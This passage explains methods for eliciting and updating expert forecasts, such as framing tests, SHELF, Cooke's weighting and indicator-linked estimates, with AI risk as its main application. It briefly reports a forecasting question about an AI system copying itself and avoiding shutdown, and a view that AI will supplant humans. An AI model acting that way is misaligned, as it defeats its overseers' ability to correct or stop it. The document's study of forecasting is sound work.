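Wiser and colleagues studied one technology, so their result might have been bad luck. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared past expert forecasts for several energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. They also used simple statistical models to forecast 2019 costs from earlier data alone.

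Some of these models assume that the past rate of change will continue. Others use Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 15%, three doublings reduce the cost to 0.85³, or about 61%, of its original level. The models use the size of past errors to put a range around each forecast.

The models' ranges, meant to contain the true cost nine times out of ten, were much more likely to include it than the experts' ranges, and the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs. But both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think that government policies and market changes had altered the whole energy sector. A subsidy that speeds up wind farm construction can cause this error, because a model that extends the past rate of change will predict too slow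 a fall in costs. Wright's law can account for the extra construction, but only if the forecaster predicts how much there will be.

Experts have given ranges that are too narrow in every field where researchers have tested them, from engineers' predictions of an embankment's height to experts' estimates of energy costs. The direction of the error varies. Wind experts were too cautious, as forecasters of AI benchmarks have often been, while participants in the 2022 tournament were too hopeful about green hydrogen and carbon removal. Perhaps experts underestimate technologies that companies are already building in large numbers and overestimate those that don't yet have a large market. That would fit wind and hydrogen, but it is an after-the-fact explanation of a handful of cases.

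AI stands out more for how fast it changes than for the direction of errors in expert estimates. Suppose each survey appears nine months after the experts answer. In that time, the cost of onshore wind power falls by about 9% at its 2014 to 2019 pace. The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 falls by about 31% at its average pace from 2019 to 2025. The time horizon of the best AI systems grows 5.7-fold at METR's latest doubling time. These quantities measure different things, but a delay that hardly matters for a wind power survey can make an AI survey badly out of date.

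Researchers with a long record of measured costs can hide the last few years, forecast them from the earlier ones and count the errors, as Meng and colleagues did. Nobody can do this for the probability of an AI catastrophe, because it is not measured each year. Researchers can extend the trend in AI's time horizons, but they must then judge how long a time horizon would make a system dangerous, because no calculation links the two. For quantum computers, Gidney's calculations provide such a link by estimating the size of machine that could break RSA-2048, though even that estimate changed 20-fold in six years.

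## Methods for better questions and fresher estimates

No wording is neutral, but researchers can measure how much it affects the answers. They can also decide in advance when to ask again, because AI will keep changing while they write up their results.

### Two wordings, one expert

The best-tested remedy for framing effects is to assign experts to different wordings at random, which is how AI Impacts found its largest gaps. Researchers can then publish the result for each wording beside the combined figure. This method shows how much the answers depend on the wording, but not which wording is better. It also leaves fewer experts per wording, so a panel of 60 split across three wordings gives only 20 answers for each.

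Asking each expert the same question in two forms requires fewer people than giving each form to a separate group. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an event by 2036 at 10%, and later in the interview says the chance will reach 10% in 2031. The interviewer shows her both answers and asks which she wants to keep. She may realise that 2031 was her guess at the earliest possible date. Researchers should record both original answers as well as the reconciled one, because people can make two numbers match without thinking more about the technology.

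The evidence that reconciliation works is thin. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten questions with known answers. On the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people, one specialist's answers were far from those of the other two. There was no such split on the six questions about percentages. The specialists' views moved closer together after they discussed the questions, so the discussion may have corrected an effect of the question format, though the apparent effect involved only one specialist and four questions.

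### Distributions, sums and trial runs

Asking experts for a whole distribution helps even when the reader wants only one number. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. Averaging their full distributions and taking the median of the result gave a number close to 200. Over 570 such predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times as large as the error from averaging distributions.

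Averaging experts' probability distributions is better than averaging the ends of their ranges, because it preserves the possibilities each expert considers likely. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, where neither expects it to be.

Software can also check whether an expert's answers fit together. In the motor neurone study, experts estimated how often the standard test detects the disease at a first visit, and how often it detects a missed case six months later. Answers of 60% and 50% would imply that 20% of patients (0.4 × 0.5) are diagnosed only at the second visit. The program displayed this figure with a picture of 100 patients, and the expert could then revise any answer that looked wrong.

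Correcting the numbers afterwards is a poor substitute for asking better questions. The doctors in Tel Aviv gave four probabilities that added up to 164%. Dividing each by 1.64 brings the total to 100%, but it lowers the estimated chance of dying in hospital from 14% to 8.5% whether or not that estimate was wrong. Answers can also be consistent but wrong. In a survey on the use of AI at work, METR (2026) removed only 3% of respondents for anomalous answers, but still suspected that the highest estimates of AI's benefits were overstated.

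Researchers can catch many misunderstandings by first asking a few people from the intended panel to think aloud while answering the question, and listening for what each term means to them. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999) found several problems by working with just two cancer specialists. The specialists struggled with mathematical notation, tended to space their marks attractively when marking several probabilities on one line, and could not picture 100 patients with a rare combination of symptoms. The researchers switched to plain sentences beside a scale with both words and numbers. The specialists liked this format, and it let them give 150 to 200 probabilities an hour.

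Even on the new scale, people disagreed about what "improbable" meant. In the researchers' earlier tests, people had placed it at about 15%, but the specialists took it to mean 5% or less, since oncologists avoid telling patients that anything is impossible. When a risk is rare and readings of a word differ threefold, the choice of that word could matter more than any other choice in the survey.

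### Three protocols

Formal protocols combine several of these remedies. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, aims for a distribution that the whole group accepts:

1. A facilitator trains the experts in probability and gives them a practice question.
2. The experts describe their expertise, their evidence and any interest they have in the result.
3. Each expert privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles (the points with a quarter of the probability below and above them).
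4. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, and the group discusses why the curves differ.
5. The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator explains what the agreed curve implies, and the group adjusts it if necessary.

The imaginary observer makes it easier for experts to agree on a curve without giving up their own opinions.

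Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, tests experts instead of having them negotiate. Besides the questions under study, experts answer test questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. About one true answer in ten should fall outside the outer two values. If four out of ten do, the expert looks overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would miss at least that many only 1.3% of the time. Cooke's accuracy score is a similar probability, based on how many true answers fall into each of the four intervals formed by the three values.

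The organisers weight each expert by multiplying their accuracy score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If Ann scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, while Ben scores 0.05 and 2, their products are 0.5 and 0.1, so Ann gets 83% of the weight and Ben 17%. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

The IDEA protocol has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first answer alone, then see each other's answers and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. They then give a final answer in private, and the organisers combine these answers mathematically. When estimating the probability of an event, each expert gives the lowest and then the highest plausible value, followed by a best guess. Experts don't have to agree, so disagreement remains visible in the result.

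Williams and colleagues compared SHELF, Cooke's method and a simple average on their ten test questions. The medians from Cooke's method were closest to the truth, while SHELF did best on two scores based on the whole distribution. But SHELF had an advantage because the specialists had already answered the same questions alone.

In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues tested IDEA in the US intelligence tournament that produced the superforecasters. Most participants' forecasts were more accurate after the discussion. No comparison group answered twice without a discussion, so the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. Participants who gave narrower ranges were no more accurate than the others, which is a reason not to give confident experts more weight.

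### Does weighting by test scores work?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, checked Cooke's method on held-out test questions because the answers to the real questions rarely become available. In a study with ten test questions, they would calculate the experts' weights from eight, score the weighted forecast on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 possible pairs.

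Weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the analysis to 49 studies and counted 42 wins, far more than chance would produce. But the score was the product of accuracy and information, and on accuracy alone the weighted forecasts did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54. They won because their ranges were narrower. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports the same trade-off in panels for the World Health Organization, where the weighted forecasts had the better combined score in only 62% of cases. Narrower ranges help someone planning food inspections, but the trade-off seems less attractive for a possible catastrophe, where the extremes matter most.

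Earlier checks by other researchers gave mixed results. In one, weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Most of these checks removed one test question at a time. Colson and Cooke argue that this biases the results against weighting, because removing a question that an expert answered well lowers that expert's weight just before the test on that question.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe challenged the method itself in 2015, arguing that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure and that ten test questions are too few. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke's reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that their evaluation had not used the large public record of expert performance. Cooke and colleagues later shuffled the answers at random among the members of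 each panel. If high scores were only luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. They did not, which shows that some experts are better than others at this. But that does not mean ten questions are enough to find them, and in Hanea and colleagues' tournament data the gain from weighting was too small to be statistically significant.

The weights can also depend on the framing effects that a protocol is supposed to control. In the motor neurone study, the specialist who gave unusual answers to the four questions asking for figures per 100,000 people got a weight of zero. Without those questions, the same specialist would have had the largest weight of the three, at 45%. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two surgical residents out of nine participants received 93% of the weight, and the panel's estimates of patients' risk of death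 fell. The residents may have deserved that much weight, but readers should know that two of the nine people produced nearly the whole result.

### Test questions for events without precedent

A panel on AI catastrophe could answer test questions about next year's benchmark scores. However, Cooke's accuracy score treats test questions as independent, and one advance in language models could push 20 benchmark scores above every expert's upper limits at once. An expert with reasonable ranges would then appear to have made 20 mistakes instead of one. Calleo (2026) simulated this problem in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* and found that the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

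Adding questions helps less when the questions are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand questions are equivalent to no more than about 15 independent ones. Calleo proposes corrected scores, but the conclusion about an individual expert still depends on how the analyst models the connections between questions.

Estimates of rare events are harder to check. An expert who gives good 90% ranges may still be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk. If an expert gives 20 independent events a 1% chance each and the true chance is 3%, there is a 54% probability that none of them happens and the expert looks right. The 2022 tournament does not help identify the better estimates of extinction risk, because participants' accuracy on its early questions had almost no relationship to their estimates of that risk.

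Test questions are still worth including because they can reveal experts whose ranges are far too narrow, and they give everyone practice. However, a good score does not show that an expert's judgement is reliable for an event that has never happened. For such events, organisers would do better to weight experts equally in the headline figure and publish the figure weighted by test scores beside it.

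### Tying an estimate to an indicator

The simplest remedy for outdated estimates is to print the elicitation date beside each one. Repeating the survey takes more work and is most informative when the same people answer. In its 2026 survey, METR instead asked respondents the same question about three dates. They estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and would multiply it by 2.5 in March 2027. This method gives a trend from a single survey, but respondents had to estimate the 2025 figure from memory, and later events may have changed their recollection.

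Organisers can also ask for estimates at several levels of a measurable indicator. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, did this with Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. They told experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They then showed the experts five problems of increasing difficulty and asked, for each one, how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest problem its AI model could solve. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest problems.

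A reader can update such an estimate without another survey. The best score on Cybench rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, so by December the upper figures were more relevant. But the 25% figure may have anchored the answers, and a model's score is an uncertain guide to what criminals can do with the model, as the biology trial showed for novices in a laboratory.

The indicator must also be something that would change the experts' minds. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute explored this in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They also considered several results that AI might achieve first.

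| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

If AI succeeded at the month-long projects, most of the disagreement about acceleration would disappear, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their estimates. The experts' median would barely change. If AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, neither group would change its estimates much, because many participants already expected this by 2027. The groups stayed far apart on the extreme effects, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19, even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. These results are only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some of them seem to have read the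 definitions differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already looked for such indicators in its 2023 adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people concerned about AI and eleven skeptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but many participants said the project's arguments were not why their estimates had changed.

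One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' answers implied that learning the outcome would narrow the gap between a typical pair by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

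An event can be a useful trigger for updating an estimate even if its average effect is small. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The change is usually small, but if the event happens, anyone still quoting 25% is giving about four times the person's current estimate.

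### Deciding in advance when to ask again

Before collecting any answers, organisers can list the events that would prompt them to repeat the survey. Otherwise they are likely to repeat it after alarming news but not after reassuring news. The list should include events that would lower the estimate, such as a new safeguard, and a latest date for asking again if none of the events happens. It should also state when to replace the question itself, for example once leading models score near the maximum on the test it uses.

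Organisers can use a measure of technical progress to trigger each new survey, so that experts update their estimates more often when the technology advances faster. If a panel answers again after every two doublings of METR's time horizon, it will do so about every seven months at the recent pace, or every 14 months if each doubling takes seven months. The organisers could wait until two models have passed the threshold to avoid reacting to a noisy result from a single model.

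Institutions have begun to schedule regular updates. Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts, for example, write the International AI Safety Report for governments. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and shorter updates on AI's capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November 2025. Because the report mostly reviews evidence, they can revise a chapter without polling a panel.

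The July 2025 version of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets both a schedule and triggers for updating companies' reports on their models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to think that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. They also agree to update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. But an update made on time can still rest on a weak method. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts do not agree on what qualifies. Participants in their workshop also doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep its risk models up to date.

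### What the remedies cost

Every extra wording, condition and consistency check takes up experts' time. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts each had to give 50 estimates for a model of ransomware attacks, covering ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, with a range and reasons for each estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates that the work for one such model takes up to a month, part-time, and recommends spreading it out to avoid fatigue. Even in Murray and colleagues' two-hour workshop, only seven of the 11 experts who had agreed to come gave complete answers, and two experts misread the question.

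Tired experts may approve estimates without scrutinizing them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a simple way to check for this. Before sending 12 estimates to a cybersecurity expert for review, the researchers falsified three of them, along with the reasons given. The expert objected to all three. Only one person took this test, but it would be easy to repeat.

Improving a question makes its answers hard to compare with earlier ones. Organisers can measure the effect of the new wording by using both versions once, each with a random half of the panel. If the old wording gives 8% and the new one 12%, the new wording produces answers one and a half times as high. If that ratio still holds a year later, when the new wording gives 15%, the old one would have given roughly 10%. The ratio will be imprecise with small panels, so changing the wording every year would leave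 no usable trend.

Discussion rounds, second answers and consistency checks can add months to a survey, and for AI that delay can outweigh the improvement in the estimates. Organisers could publish the first-round medians within weeks, mark them as preliminary, and add the revised answers later.

### One estimate, reported in full

The survey in this table is imaginary and its figures are invented, but the report fits on half a page.

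| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "What is the probability that an epidemic caused by humans, deliberately or by accident, begins in 2029 and kills more than 100,000 people?" |
| Who answered | 60 biosecurity specialists, weighted equally |
| When they answered | 1 to 14 March 2027 (published 20 April 2027) |
| Median | 0.4% for the single year 2029 |
| Range | The middle half of the experts answered between 0.05% and 2% |
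| Effect of format | 0.5% from the 30 experts who answered in percentages, 0.3% from the 30 who answered "1 in X" |
| Condition | A randomized trial reports by the end of 2027 that at least 25% of novices complete a set of laboratory tasks with AI's help (the experts think this 10% likely) |
| Estimate if the condition is met | 1.2% |
| Estimate if it is not met | 0.3% |
| Triggers for a new survey | The condition is met, or a major country requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders |
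| Latest date for a new survey | March 2028 |

The conditional estimates agree with the headline figure, since their weighted average is 0.10 × 1.2% + 0.90 × 0.3% = 0.39%. If 30% of novices succeed in a trial reported in September 2027, readers should start from 1.2%, and the organisers should send the same question to the same 60 people. If 2027 ends without such a result, the figure to quote is 0.3%.
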